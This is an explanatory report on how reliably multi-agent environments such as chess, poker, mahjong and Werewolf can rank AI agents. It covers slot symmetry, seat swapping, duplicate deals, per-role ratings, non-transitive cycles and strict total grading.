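# Whether a multi-agent environment can rank agents reliably

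## What a ranking of agents in a shared environment depends on

A multi-agent environment is a task in which several agents act and affect one another's results, such as a game of chess, a robot soccer match or a negotiation. An agent can be anything that takes in observations and returns actions, such as a language model, a hand-written program or a person. Researchers often compare AI systems by having them play with or against each other in such environments, then rank them in a published table. A single ranking makes sense only if the results fit one order, and they may not. The order can change with the positions the agents play, the opponents they face or the rule used to compute their scores. Sometimes the results are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

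Language models have made this problem common. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a report on matches between language models on the data-science platform Kaggle, gives two reasons for moving away from fixed sets of questions. The strongest models now score near the top of many such sets, so the scores barely separate them, and the questions can leak into training data. Games avoid some of these problems because they get harder as the opponents improve, but this also means that the standard used to measure the models keeps changing.

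### Slots, teams and line-ups

*Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2014) provides the vocabulary for saying exactly what a score depends on. An environment, written μ, has a fixed number of player positions, called slots. Noughts and crosses has two slots, and five-a-side robot soccer has ten. At every step, the agent in each slot receives an observation, takes an action and then gets a reward between −1 and 1. That reward can depend on what all the agents have done so far, not just the agent receiving it.

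Two slots belong to the same team if they always receive the same reward. Noughts and crosses therefore has two teams of one slot each, {1} and {2}, and robot soccer has two teams of five, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 8, 9, 10}. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of "team". Teams are fixed by the environment, so two players who make a pact halfway through a three-player game do not become a team, because their rewards can still differ.

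An environment does not include the agents, so a match also needs a line-up, which is an ordered list of agents. The first agent takes slot 1, the second takes slot 2, and so on. The same agent may appear twice, as when a chess program plays itself. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo write μ[l] for environment μ with line-up l, and $R_i(\mu[l])$ for the expected average reward of the agent in slot i. Agents and environments can both involve chance, so the result of a single match is one draw from a distribution whose mean is $R_i$. Nobody observes this mean directly, so every published results table holds estimates of it.

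If slot 1 is White in chess, then $R_1(\mu[(A,B)])$ is A's expected result with White against B, and $R_2(\mu[(B,A)])$ is A's expected result with Black against B. An environment is symmetric if swapping agents between slots never changes their expected results. Many popular games are not symmetric, so these two values can differ.

Line-ups draw on two groups of agents. The evaluated agents are the ones being ranked, and the populating agents fill the remaining slots as opponents and teammates. In a round-robin tournament, where every agent plays every other, the two groups are the same. In Game Arena's chess matches, the language models played each other, so each was both an evaluated agent and a populating agent for the others. They also played Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, at several skill levels. Stockfish served only as a populating agent, to tie the results to an outside scale.

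### Why the score is relative

A model that answers 80 of 100 fixed questions correctly keeps that score whatever other models do. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) calls this setting agent-versus-task and separates it from agent-versus-agent, where the task is to beat another agent. An agent's 70% win rate in the second setting means nothing unless we know which opponents it played. A lopsided choice of questions also biases the average on a fixed test, but the questions stay the same, while the pool of opponents changes whenever an agent enters or leaves.

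Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo make the same point about animals. Lions are good at predicting how zebras move and may be worse at catching other prey, so a lion's hunting record depends partly on what it hunts. Teammates make ranking harder still, since a mediocre soccer robot with four excellent teammates will win many matches.

Ratings also depend on which agents are compared. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), a comparison of language models at board games, centres its ratings on 1500 within each comparison population. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues instead set their lowest-rated chess model to 0. A 1325 on one scale therefore can't be compared with a 1325 on the other, even though both come from the same formula.

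How much a ranking is distorted when agents face different opponents has to be measured. *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player strategy benchmark, warns that points per match are not directly comparable between models that met different opponents. Yet correcting for the opponents with a statistical model barely changed the ranking, and the rank correlation between the two orders was about 0.99.

### Ability as a weighted sum

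The 2014 definition came from an attempt to make social intelligence testable. Psychologists had described social intelligence in phrases such as "facility in dealing with human beings", but tested it with tasks only loosely connected to that description, such as matching an emotion to a face. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo wanted to derive a test from a formal definition instead. They started from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter made this precise by adding up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones.

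An environment picked at random from that enormous set will almost never contain anything social, so someone has to put the other agents in. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) did this by experiment, placing learning algorithms in competitive and cooperative settings among agents of different degrees of intelligence. The 2014 paper turned the other agents into an explicit term of the definition:

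$$V_i(\pi,\mu) = \sum_{l} w_L(l)\, R_i(\mu[l \leftarrow \pi])$$

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} w_M(\mu) \sum_{i} w_S(i,\mu)\, V_i(\pi,\mu)$$

Here π is the agent under evaluation, $V_i(\pi,\mu)$ is its average result in slot i of environment μ, and Υ(π) is its ability over all slots and environments. The list l names the agents that fill every slot except slot i, and the arrow inserts π into slot i. Following the two lines in order, the calculation starts with π's expected reward in one slot of one environment, with the other slots filled. It then averages that reward over the ways of filling the other slots, then over the slots π could hold, then over the environments. If each set of weights sums to 1, Υ(π) stays between −1 and 1.

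An agent's measured ability can depend heavily on the weights, as an invented example shows. The only environment is noughts and crosses, with reward 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and there are two populating agents, X and Y. Moving first, π averages 0.6 against X and 0.4 against Y. Moving second, it averages 0.2 against X and −0.4 against Y. Equal weights give π an ability of 0.2. Putting all the slot weight on moving first raises this to 0.5, and putting it all on moving second lowers it to −0.1. With equal slot weights, π's ability is 0.4 if X is the only opponent and 0 if Y is. Each of these values measures π's ability under a different weighting, and none is more correct than the others.

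In practice, the environment weight $w_M$ determines what the ranking measures. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first in Game Arena's main chess competition and eighth of ten in its poker competition, where GPT-5.2 came first. Combining the two games into one ranking requires deciding how much weight to give each, and those weights can determine which model ranks first. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report the games separately for now, but they plan a combined rating.

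The slot weight $w_S$ sets how much each position counts. Game Arena's chess gives each model 20 games with White and 20 with Black against every opponent, so each position has a weight of one half. Skewed slot weights would matter a good deal in a game like UNO. In *LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO* (2025), the opening player won most often in baseline runs of 10,000 games between agents of the same type.

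The line-up weight $w_L$ covers opponents and teammates, and most of the judgement goes into choosing it. *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2015) recommends a varied population that includes random, fixed-policy and learning agents as well as people. The 2014 paper also offers a shortcut, which is to give each agent in the population its own weight and multiply these weights to get the weight of a line-up. In team games, this can give very little weight to strong teams. If one very strong soccer agent has a weight of 0.1 and fills all four teammate slots, those slots contribute a factor of 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand, to the line-up's weight, so almost none of the resulting score reflects how the evaluated agent plays in an excellent team.

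The weights are also separate from the schedule of matches. A line-up's weight is how much it matters, and the schedule determines how often it is played. An organiser may have good reason to play an unimportant pairing many times because it is informative. The 2014 test procedure therefore multiplies each sampled result by the line-up's weight. If the organiser simply averages the results of the matches played, the schedule in effect determines the weights. In the 2015 paper, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo divide the error of a test into two kinds. Choosing matches badly causes systematic error, while playing too few matches, or matches that are too short, causes random error.

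### Ratings, rankings and the Elo formula

The weighted sum is a rating because it gives each agent a number, whereas a ranking gives only the order. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) defines a ranking as a total order, in which every agent has its own place. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) defines it more loosely as a partial order, which can leave some pairs of agents unordered. The simplest rating it describes is an agent's mean result against all the others. Marris and colleagues point out that this rating depends heavily on which opponents happen to be available, because it treats every opponent as equally likely to turn up.

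The best-known rating is Elo, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess players. It predicts the probability that agent i beats agent j from their ratings θ:

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\theta_j - \theta_i)/400}}$$

In Game Arena's chess results, Gemini 3 Flash Preview is rated 1297 and OpenAI's o3, one place lower, is rated 1009. These ratings give Gemini 3 Flash Preview an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^((1009 − 1297)/400)), or about 0.84 per game, counting a draw as half a win. By the same calculation, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one place above Gemini 3 Flash Preview at 1325, has an expected score of only 0.54 against it. The ranking alone doesn't show that the first gap is much wider than the second.

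The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so the zero point is arbitrary. It also assumes that this difference alone can account for every pair's results.

### Four agents that fit no single order

Sorting agents by rating always produces an order, even when the match results don't fit one. This payoff table covers four invented agents in a two-player game without draws. Each cell is the share of matches that the row agent wins against the column agent, averaged over both player slots.

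| | A | B | C | D | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.633 |
| B | 0.30 | – | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.600 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.30 | – | 0.80 | 0.567 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | – | 0.200 |

Mean win rate ranks the agents A, B, C, D, but C beats A 60% of the time. These are the true win rates, so more matches would not remove the conflict. Any order of A, B and C contradicts at least one of their three pairings. A comes first only because it loses to C less often than B loses to A or C loses to B. If C beat A 70% of the time, all three would have a mean win rate of 0.600.

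D's last place, however, is reliable, because the other three agents all beat it by the same margin. A ranking can therefore be reliable at the bottom even when it is unreliable at the top.

In the same table, the choice of agents that populate the environment can put any of A, B and C first among the three. If every agent faces the same single opponent, and a match against one's own copy counts as 50%, C ranks first when the opponent is A, A when it is B, and B when it is C. When the opponent is D, the three tie at 80%.

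Real programs have produced similar cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues discuss three Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games.

A cycle is only one of the ways in which a ranking can fail:

- Some slots may be better than others, so that agents who held them more often rank too high.
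- The pairwise results may contain a cycle, and then every order contradicts some of them.
- The environment may hardly separate the agents, which leaves ties or near-ties for small accidents to decide.
- One number per agent may predict individual pairings badly, even where the order is right.
- With too few matches, luck alone can produce an order, or a cycle.
- A different set of opponents may reverse two agents whose results against each other have not changed; Balduzzi and colleagues note that copies of an agent it beats are enough to inflate an agent's Elo rating.
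- A different rating rule may reorder the agents, as in *GENSTRAT* (2026), where language models played for chips and the order by wins had a rank correlation of only 0.77 with the order by winning margins.
- The order may hold in one environment and break down in the next, as it did between chess and poker.

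## Checking whether player positions are equivalent, and correcting for those that are not

In game theory, a game is symmetric if the payoff for a strategy depends only on which strategies the other players use, not on who plays which. In a symmetric environment, changing the order of the agents therefore doesn't change any agent's result, so no agent can rank too high just because it held a better position more often than its rivals.

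### Symmetry when slots form teams

This definition fails when some slots share a reward. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo show why with four slots in two teams, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the line-up (π₁, π₂, π₃, π₄). Teammates always receive the same reward, so π₁ and π₂ both get some value a, while π₃ and π₄ both get b. Swapping π₂ and π₃ gives the line-up (π₁, π₃, π₂, π₄). If every agent keeps its result, π₁ still gets a and π₃ still gets b. But these two are now teammates and must get the same reward, so a = b. The same argument applies to any line-up. A team game therefore satisfies the definition only if everyone in a match gets the same result, so it can't be used to rank agents.

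The 2014 repair is to consider only the reorderings that keep teammates together. Four agents can sit in 24 orders, and eight of these keep both pairs intact. The order (π₃, π₄, π₂, π₁) is one of the eight, because π₃ and π₄ are still together, as are π₁ and π₂. Write τ for the division of slots into teams and σ(l, τ) for the permitted reorderings of a line-up l. An environment μ is symmetric if all its teams have the same number of slots and, for every line-up l, every slot i and every l′ in σ(l, τ),

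$$R_i(\mu[l]) = R_{i'}(\mu[l'])$$

where i′ is the slot that the agent from slot i holds after the reordering. This is the form that Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo gave in 2015, using expected results. The 2014 version compares the distributions of whole reward sequences, but for a ranking by average result, equal expectations are enough.

Two checks are enough to cover all eight orders. If neither swapping slots 1 and 2 nor exchanging the two teams changes any agent's expected result in any line-up, then none of the other orders does either, because each can be reached by a sequence of these two moves.

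The definition is meant to guarantee that an agent gets the same result in every slot, so it requires teams of equal size. Without this condition, a chase with three predators and one prey could satisfy the equation even though hunting and fleeing are different tasks. The only reorderings that keep teammates together shuffle the predators among themselves, so the equation holds whenever the predator slots are interchangeable.

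Few environments meet the full definition, so Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also define weaker forms:

- Intra-team symmetry means that agents can trade places within their team without affecting results.
- Partial inter-team symmetry means that any two teams of the same size can trade places without affecting results.
- Total inter-team symmetry means that any two teams can trade places, which presupposes that all teams are the same size.

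Full symmetry is intra-team symmetry plus total inter-team symmetry. An evaluator can use the weaker forms to decide what to rotate. Chess trivially has intra-team symmetry because each team has one member, so the evaluator only has to rotate the colours. In a soccer game with a special goalkeeper slot, the teams may be able to swap ends without affecting the result, but each team's result still depends on which agent keeps goal.

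### Matching pennies fails and the prisoner's dilemma passes

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The player in slot 1 wins if the coins match, and the player in slot 2 wins if they differ. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo test the game with an agent that always plays Tails. When it plays a copy of itself, the coins always match, so it scores 1 in slot 1 and −1 in slot 2. The game therefore fails the test for symmetry, which requires equal results in both slots here because swapping two identical agents leaves the line-up unchanged.

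In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each decide whether to blame the other for a crime. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo rescale the prison terms to rewards between −1 and 1. Each suspect gets 0.33 if both cooperate by staying silent and −0.33 if both blame. If only one blames, that suspect gets 1 and the silent one gets −1. The difference from matching pennies shows up when the two players trade actions:

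| Game | Slot 1 plays | Slot 2 plays | Reward in slot 1 | Reward in slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | Heads | Tails | −1 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | Tails | Heads | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Blame | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Blame | Cooperate | 1 | −1 |

If two agents swap slots but keep their actions, the −1 payoff stays with slot 1 in matching pennies, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it still goes to the agent that cooperated. Both slots in the prisoner's dilemma also have the same actions, and each agent sees its opponent's previous move, so the slots remain equivalent in repeated play.

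A simple first test for other environments with equal teams is to fill every slot with copies of one agent, as in the always-Tails match, and compare the slots' scores. A difference beyond chance shows that the environment is asymmetric, but finding no difference is only weak evidence that it is symmetric. For example, an agent that picks Heads or Tails at random averages 0 in both slots of matching pennies, so testing with it would never reveal the asymmetry.

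When an environment is symmetric, the evaluator can keep the agent under test in slot 1, and the slot weights $w_S$ don't matter because every slot gives the same number. In a two-slot game, a round-robin among ten agents then takes 45 line-ups instead of 90. Without symmetry, the evaluator must also calculate other properties for every pair of slots, including the grading scores that measure how well results fit a single order. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo treat symmetry as a practical convenience, and an environment can be a good test of social behaviour without it.

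### Measuring the gap between slots

Most environments are too complicated to check a payoff table by hand, so researchers estimate the gap between positions from self-play. In *Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the champion program of a 2022 mahjong competition play 557,056 games against copies of itself. It won 26.19% of games from the first seat, 25.21% from the second, 23.85% from the third and 22.45% from the fourth, each with a margin of error of 0.11 percentage points. Moving early clearly helps, but a smaller trial could easily miss the effect. With 500 games, the margin of error on each win rate would be about 3.8 points, roughly the difference between the first and fourth seats.

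Position effects measured with one program may also not hold for others. *LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO* reports an advantage for the opening player with both random and rule-based agents, in two-player and three-player games.

Game Arena includes a version of Werewolf, a game whose slots are unequal by design. Eight players secretly receive roles. Two are Werewolves, who choose a player to eliminate each night. The other six form the village team: a Seer, who learns one player's role each night; a Doctor, who protects one player each night; and four Villagers with no special power. By day, the survivors debate and vote on whom to exile. The village wins by exiling both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they equal the surviving village team in number. Teams of two and six can't be symmetric, but the organisers could still try to give both sides a fair chance.

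Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues measured the balance by having one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, control all eight players for 500 games under each of four rule sets.

| Rules | Village win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard: the Doctor may protect itself, and a tied vote removes a player at random | 73.4% ± 3.9 |
| As above, but the Doctor may not protect itself | 72.4% ± 3.9 |
| As above, but ties remove nobody, and players speak and vote in a fixed order | 60.6% ± 4.3 |
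| As above, but the order rotates, and the Doctor may not protect the same player on consecutive nights | 56.7% ± 4.3 |

Under the standard rules, the village had a simple winning plan in which the Seer announced itself at once and the Doctor protected it every night. Game Arena adopted the last set of rules, which lowered the village's win rate by almost 17 points. It is unclear which change caused this, because the biggest drop came when the tie rule and the speaking order changed together, and the final drop of 3.9 points is within the range of chance for samples of 500. The village still wins more than half the time under the adopted rules.

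Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues acknowledge that the win rates would shift with a different model. Even a self-play win rate of exactly 50% would only mean that one model does equally well on both sides. Symmetry would require equal results for every agent, and another model might be excellent as a villager but very bad at lying.

### Swapping slots and averaging

The simplest correction is to have agents swap slots and average the results, as Game Arena does in chess with 20 games per colour for each pair. If A's expected result against B is d + s in slot 1 and d − s in slot 2, the average is d. The slot advantage s cancels even if it differs between pairs of agents.

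Having each agent play every position equally often corrects for unequal positions only if the positions also balance within each pairing. In chess, an agent that always plays White against B and Black against C may play each colour equally often overall, but White's advantage will make it look too strong against B and too weak against C.

Balancing every pairing takes many more matches as the number of slots grows. Four mahjong players can be seated in 24 ways, and the Werewolf roles can be assigned to eight different agents in 840 ways. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) only balances the seats overall. In each of its three-player games, every agent (a language model together with the software that runs it) appears 12 times, four times in each seat. Each appearance brings two opponents, so an agent has 24 meetings, too few to face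 all 11 rivals from every seat. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem while developing its programs by giving all the other seats to a single opponent, so a candidate needs only one match per seat to cover every arrangement.

Some environments have more than one asymmetry, and each needs its own swap. In a debate between two language models, one model defends the correct answer and one speaks first. The debate tournament in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) runs every pairing four times, so that each player defends each side once as the first speaker and once as the second. Swapping only the sides would let one player keep the advantage of speaking first. A judge model assigns a probability to each player having won, and the sum of the log probabilities over all four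 debates decides the match.

When swapping is impractical, an evaluator can give the worse slots a handicap instead. Wang and colleagues wanted mahjong to be fair for online players who meet for a single game. Their self-play scores averaged 1.0, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.1 points from the first seat to the fourth, so they proposed that the first two players pay 1.0 and 0.4 points and the last two receive 0.3 and 1.1. They tried this on the four best programs from the 2022 competition. For a reference ranking, they played 1,024 sets of tiles in all 24 seatings. Then they fixed the seats and dealt new tiles for every game:

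| Program | All 24 seatings | Fixed seats | Fixed seats with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.835 | 3.323 | 2.323 |
| Agent 2 | 0.215 | −0.048 | −0.448 |
| Agent 3 | −0.422 | −1.705 | −0.605 |
| Agent 4 | −0.627 | −1.570 | −1.270 |

With fixed seats, Agent 3 fell behind Agent 4. Agent 3 received 1.1 points of compensation, so it must have had the fourth seat, the worst one, and the compensation put the two back in order. Wang and colleagues tried four of the 24 possible seatings and recovered the reference ranking in almost every case; the exception involved two programs with very close scores. The gaps between programs were less reliable. Agent 1 still scores 2.323 with compensation, against 0.835 in the full rotation. Compensation assumes that a seat is worth the same number of points to every agent, an assumption that rotating the seats avoids. I would trust compensated scores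 for a rough order but not for a rating.

Averaging over slots also doesn't widen the range of situations the agents face. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues noticed that all the models in their chess competition favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, so they ran a second competition in which games started from 20 popular openings. The ranking barely changed, though Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which were close in both competitions, traded first and second place.

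### Replaying the same deals with the seats exchanged

Even if two agents swap seats many times in a card game, one may still get better cards. Duplicate poker reduces this luck by playing every deal twice. The agents swap seats for the second play, with the same cards in the same places, so each agent plays both the strong hand and the weak one.

The gain depends on how A's results in the two plays are related. If each play has variance σ² and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average is

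$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

A's results on two unrelated deals have a correlation of ρ = 0. Mirrored deals should push ρ below zero, because cards that win money for A in one play win money for B in the other. At ρ = −0.5, mirroring halves the variance, as would playing twice as many hands. As *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points out, each pair of plays then counts as a single measurement. A margin of error calculated as if the two plays were independent will be wrong.

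Game Arena's poker is a two-player form of Texas hold'em. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues shuffle the decks in advance for sequences of 100 hands, and the models play each sequence twice, exchanging seats and cards the second time. The ten models form 45 pairs, and each pair plays 10,000 deals twice, for a total of 900,000 hands. According to their report, earlier poker benchmarks for language models had never used mirrored hands like these, although they are standard in computer poker.

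Playing the same cards twice still leaves quite a lot of luck in the results. The models don't act the same way in both plays, and once their actions differ, they face different situations. They also see earlier hands in a sequence, so the two plays can differ more as the sequence goes on. After about 180,000 hands per model, o3 had won 30 big blinds per 100 hands (95% interval 22 to 38) and Grok 4 had won 27 (15 to 39). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. These results don't establish which of the two is the better player.

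Mirroring also fails if a player remembers the deal. An evaluator can erase a program's memory between plays, but not a person's. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* describes the usual workaround, in which two people play as a pair against two copies of the program. The two people play the same deals in separate rooms, and each gets the cards that the other's opponent gets.

For poker programs, statisticians can remove still more luck by calculation. The evaluation of the program Libratus kept four professional players busy for 20 days, so there is a strong incentive to learn more from each hand. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, start from a rough estimate v of how good a situation is for the agent, and use it to adjust each result for the random events along the way. Simplified, the adjustment is:

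$$\text{adjusted result} = \text{result} - \sum_k \left( v_k - \mathbb{E}[v_k] \right)$$

Here $v_k$ is the estimate after the k-th random event, and $\mathbb{E}[v_k]$ is its average over all possible outcomes of that event. A lucky card raises $v_k$ above that average, and the formula subtracts the excess. Each bracket averages zero, so the adjustment introduces no bias even if the estimates are poor, though poor estimates remove less luck. The method treats an agent's own random choices the same way if the evaluator knows their probabilities. In no-limit poker it can cut the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) notes that the savings grow with the number of players whose strategy is known. This limits the savings for language models, which normally return an action without the probabilities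 of the alternatives. The adjustment also does not balance the seats, so the agents still have to trade places.

### A separate rating for each role

Chess players do much the same thing with either colour, but a Werewolf player who draws the Seer role has a different job from one who draws a Werewolf role. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that raw win rates in such a game combine a model's skill with its luck in drawing roles, and they estimate skill in each role separately.

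Chance differences in role assignment are a minor problem at this scale. Eight models filled eight seats in 31,472 games, so each model held about 31,000 seats on average. With that many random draws, a model's share of Werewolf seats will typically differ from 25% by about a quarter of a percentage point. Since the village wins 56.7% of self-play games, this would change the model's overall win rate by only about 0.03 percentage points.

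A more serious reason to separate the roles is that a plain average weights each role by how often it occurs, and playing more games doesn't fix this. Half of all seats belong to ordinary Villagers and only one in eight to the Seer, so a model can get a good average by playing the most common role well.

Game Arena's alternative starts from v(a, r), the share of games that model a won in role r. It then sets up an imaginary game with three players. One chooses a role r, and the other two each choose a model, $a_A$ and $a_B$. Their payoffs are:

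$$u_A = v(a_A, r) - v(a_B, r), \qquad u_B = -u_A, \qquad u_{\text{role}} = |u_A|$$

Each of the two model choosers scores higher by picking the model with the higher win rate in the chosen role. The role chooser scores higher by picking a role in which the two models' win rates are far apart. Suppose two models win 57% and 56% of their games as Villager, but 60% and 50% as Seer. The role chooser scores 0.01 for choosing Villager and 0.10 for choosing Seer, so the Seer role gets more weight in the rating, even though Villagers are four times as common.

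To turn this into a rating, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues solve for a correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over combinations of a role and two models from which none of the three choosers would gain by departing. Many such distributions can exist, so they use the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. An ordinary Nash equilibrium might put all its weight on one role, which would make the rating sensitive to noise in that role's results. They also replace the raw differences in win rate with the probability that one model's win rate is really higher than the other's, allowing for sampling error, so roles with noisy results count for less. A model's final rating is its average performance across the opponents and roles that the equilibrium selects.

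Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with a rating of 0.10%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview at −0.36%, GPT-5.2 at −1.12% and Claude Opus 4.5 at −1.31%. GPT-5 mini came last at −6.78%. The 95% intervals for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap almost completely, so their order is uncertain. Newer models have come out since February 2026, when the models Game Arena chose from were available, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking.

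Splitting the results by role makes the win rates less precise. Each model played the Seer about 3,900 times, which gives a margin of error of roughly 1.6 percentage points on its win rate in that role, compared with about 0.6 points over all roles. The weighting is also open to dispute, because the equilibrium gives more weight to roles that separate the models, and a role can do that without mattering much for what the evaluator wants the models to do.

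### Agents that are good in only one role

Suppose one agent wins 80% of its games as attacker and 30% as defender, while another wins 55% in both roles. Averaging over the roles gives both agents 55%, which hides the fact that the first is the better choice for someone who needs an attacker.

Zhang and colleagues found that averaging across games can hide differences in performance, just as averaging across roles can. GPT-5.6-Terra, run with the Codex software, outranked 50.2% of its opponents on average over ten board games, which makes it look middling. But it averaged 75.0% in three of the games and 36.8% in three others.

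In Werewolf, some models are weaker in particular roles. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that playing the Seer lowered the ratings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning. They suggest that these models struggle to share what they know without drawing suspicion. Every role raised the ratings of the two Gemini models and lowered that of GPT-5 mini. The researchers also estimated how a team's win rate changes when one model replaces another in a role. Substituting Gemini 3 Pro Preview always raised the estimated win rate, while the effect of substituting some mid-ranked models depended on the role.

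Yet separating the roles didn't change the ranking in the one large test available. An Elo rating that pooled all the roles put the eight models in the same order, and the full results contained no cycles. The objection is right that averaging hides information, such as a reason why Claude Sonnet 4.5 came fifth, but here that didn't affect the order. This may be partly because the models at the top were consistently good and those at the bottom consistently bad. With more specialised agents, like the two in the invented example, the choice of slot weights would decide which comes first.

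An evaluator can look for specialists by subtracting each agent's result in one slot from its result in the other, then comparing this gap with the average gap over all agents. If everyone does 5 points better with White, an agent that does 25 points better is a specialist, provided there are enough games to rule out chance. For a single pair of models in Game Arena's chess, with 20 games per colour, the margin of error on the gap can reach 31 points. Pooling a model's games against all ten opponents gives 200 per colour and reduces the margin to about 10 points, so the comparison would still detect only fairly extreme specialists.

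## Testing whether the agents fit one order

An environment can't rank agents that it doesn't tell apart, so it makes sense to check first whether different agents get different results at all. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo call this discriminating power and define it at two levels. Fine discriminating power compares two agents in the same slot of the same line-up, so that only the agent under test differs between the two matches. Coarse discriminating power compares their overall results, after averaging over line-ups:

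$$FD_i(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \sum_l w_L(l)\,\Delta\big(R_i(\mu[l \leftarrow \pi_1]),\, R_i(\mu[l \leftarrow \pi_2])\big)$$

$$CD_i(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \Delta\big(V_i(\pi_1,\mu),\, V_i(\pi_2,\mu)\big)$$

The evaluator chooses Δ, the measure of difference. With the absolute difference, FD is the average gap between the two agents' scores. If Δ is 1 when the scores differ and 0 when they are equal, FD is the weighted share of line-ups in which the two agents score differently. The evaluator then averages FD over all pairs of agents and over the slots.

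Fine discriminating power can be positive even when coarse discriminating power is zero. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70% of matches, and a match against one's own copy counts as 50%. Against A, B and C in turn, A wins 50%, 70% and 30%, while B wins 30%, 50% and 70%. The gaps are 20, 20 and 40 points, so fine discriminating power is about 0.27 for this pair, and the other two pairs give the same value. All three agents average 50%, so coarse discriminating power is zero. When Δ is the absolute difference, coarse discriminating power never exceeds fine discriminating power, because averaging can cancel gaps between agents but can't create them.

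Even a good coarse score doesn't show that the agents fit one order. In the four-agent payoff table at the start of the report, all four mean win rates differ, yet A, B and C form a cycle.

A published ranking in which every agent beats the one directly below it also doesn't show that the agents fit one order. László Rédei proved that such a list always exists when every pair has a winner. *Extension of Hyperspace Selections* (2023) covers this result and its drawbacks. The number of such lists is always odd, but it can be more than one. The four agents have three, each with a different agent first: A, B, C, D; B, C, A, D; and C, A, B, D.

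### Strict total grading

To rule out such lists, an evaluator has to compare agents that are further apart, and three agents are enough for this. Strict total grading, or STG, is the share of triples that pass the following test:

1. Take three evaluated agents and two slots, i and j. If the environment has more slots, fill them with populating agents.
2. Look for an order of the three, from worst to best, in which the worse agent of every pair gets less in slot i than the better agent gets in slot j.
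3. Score the triple 1 if such an order exists and 0 if none does.
4. Average the scores over the ways of filling the other slots, then over the triples, then over the pairs of slots, using the weights for each.

Write μ[x, y] for a match with x in slot i and y in slot j, leaving out the other slots. The order (x, y, z) passes if

$$R_i(\mu[x,y]) < R_j(\mu[x,y]), \quad R_i(\mu[y,z]) < R_j(\mu[y,z]), \quad R_i(\mu[x,z]) < R_j(\mu[x,z])$$

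The first two inequalities alone would only give a list in which each agent beats its neighbour. The third rules out cycles.

Four agents make four triples. Assume that the winner of each pairing in the payoff table is the same whichever slots the two agents hold:

| Triple | Results | Order, worst to best | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | none | 0 |
| A, B, D | A beats B, both beat D | D, B, A | 1 |
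| A, C, D | C beats A, both beat D | D, A, C | 1 |
| B, C, D | B beats C, both beat D | D, C, B | 1 |

With equal weights, STG is 3/4.

All three ordered triples include D, which everyone beats. Adding more agents like D would raise the score without removing the cycle. If A, B and C were the top three of ten agents, and the other seven lost to them and fitted one order among themselves, 119 of the 120 triples would pass and STG would be 0.992. Anyone who wants to know which agent is best should therefore also calculate STG for the leading agents alone, which is 0 for A, B and C.

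When every pair has a winner, checking groups of three is enough to show whether ten agents fit a single order. As Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026) recall in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, every longer cycle includes three agents that form a cycle themselves. Suppose W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats W. If W beats Y, then W, Y and Z form a cycle. If Y beats W, then W, X and Y do. The same argument shortens any longer cycle, so an STG of 1 guarantees a single order for the whole group.

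In STG, the evaluated agents play each other, and the populating agents only fill the remaining slots. A two-slot game has no remaining slots, so the choice of populating agents can't affect STG, although it can reverse a ranking by average result. For example, one chess model may do clearly better than another when they play each other but score worse against Stockfish.

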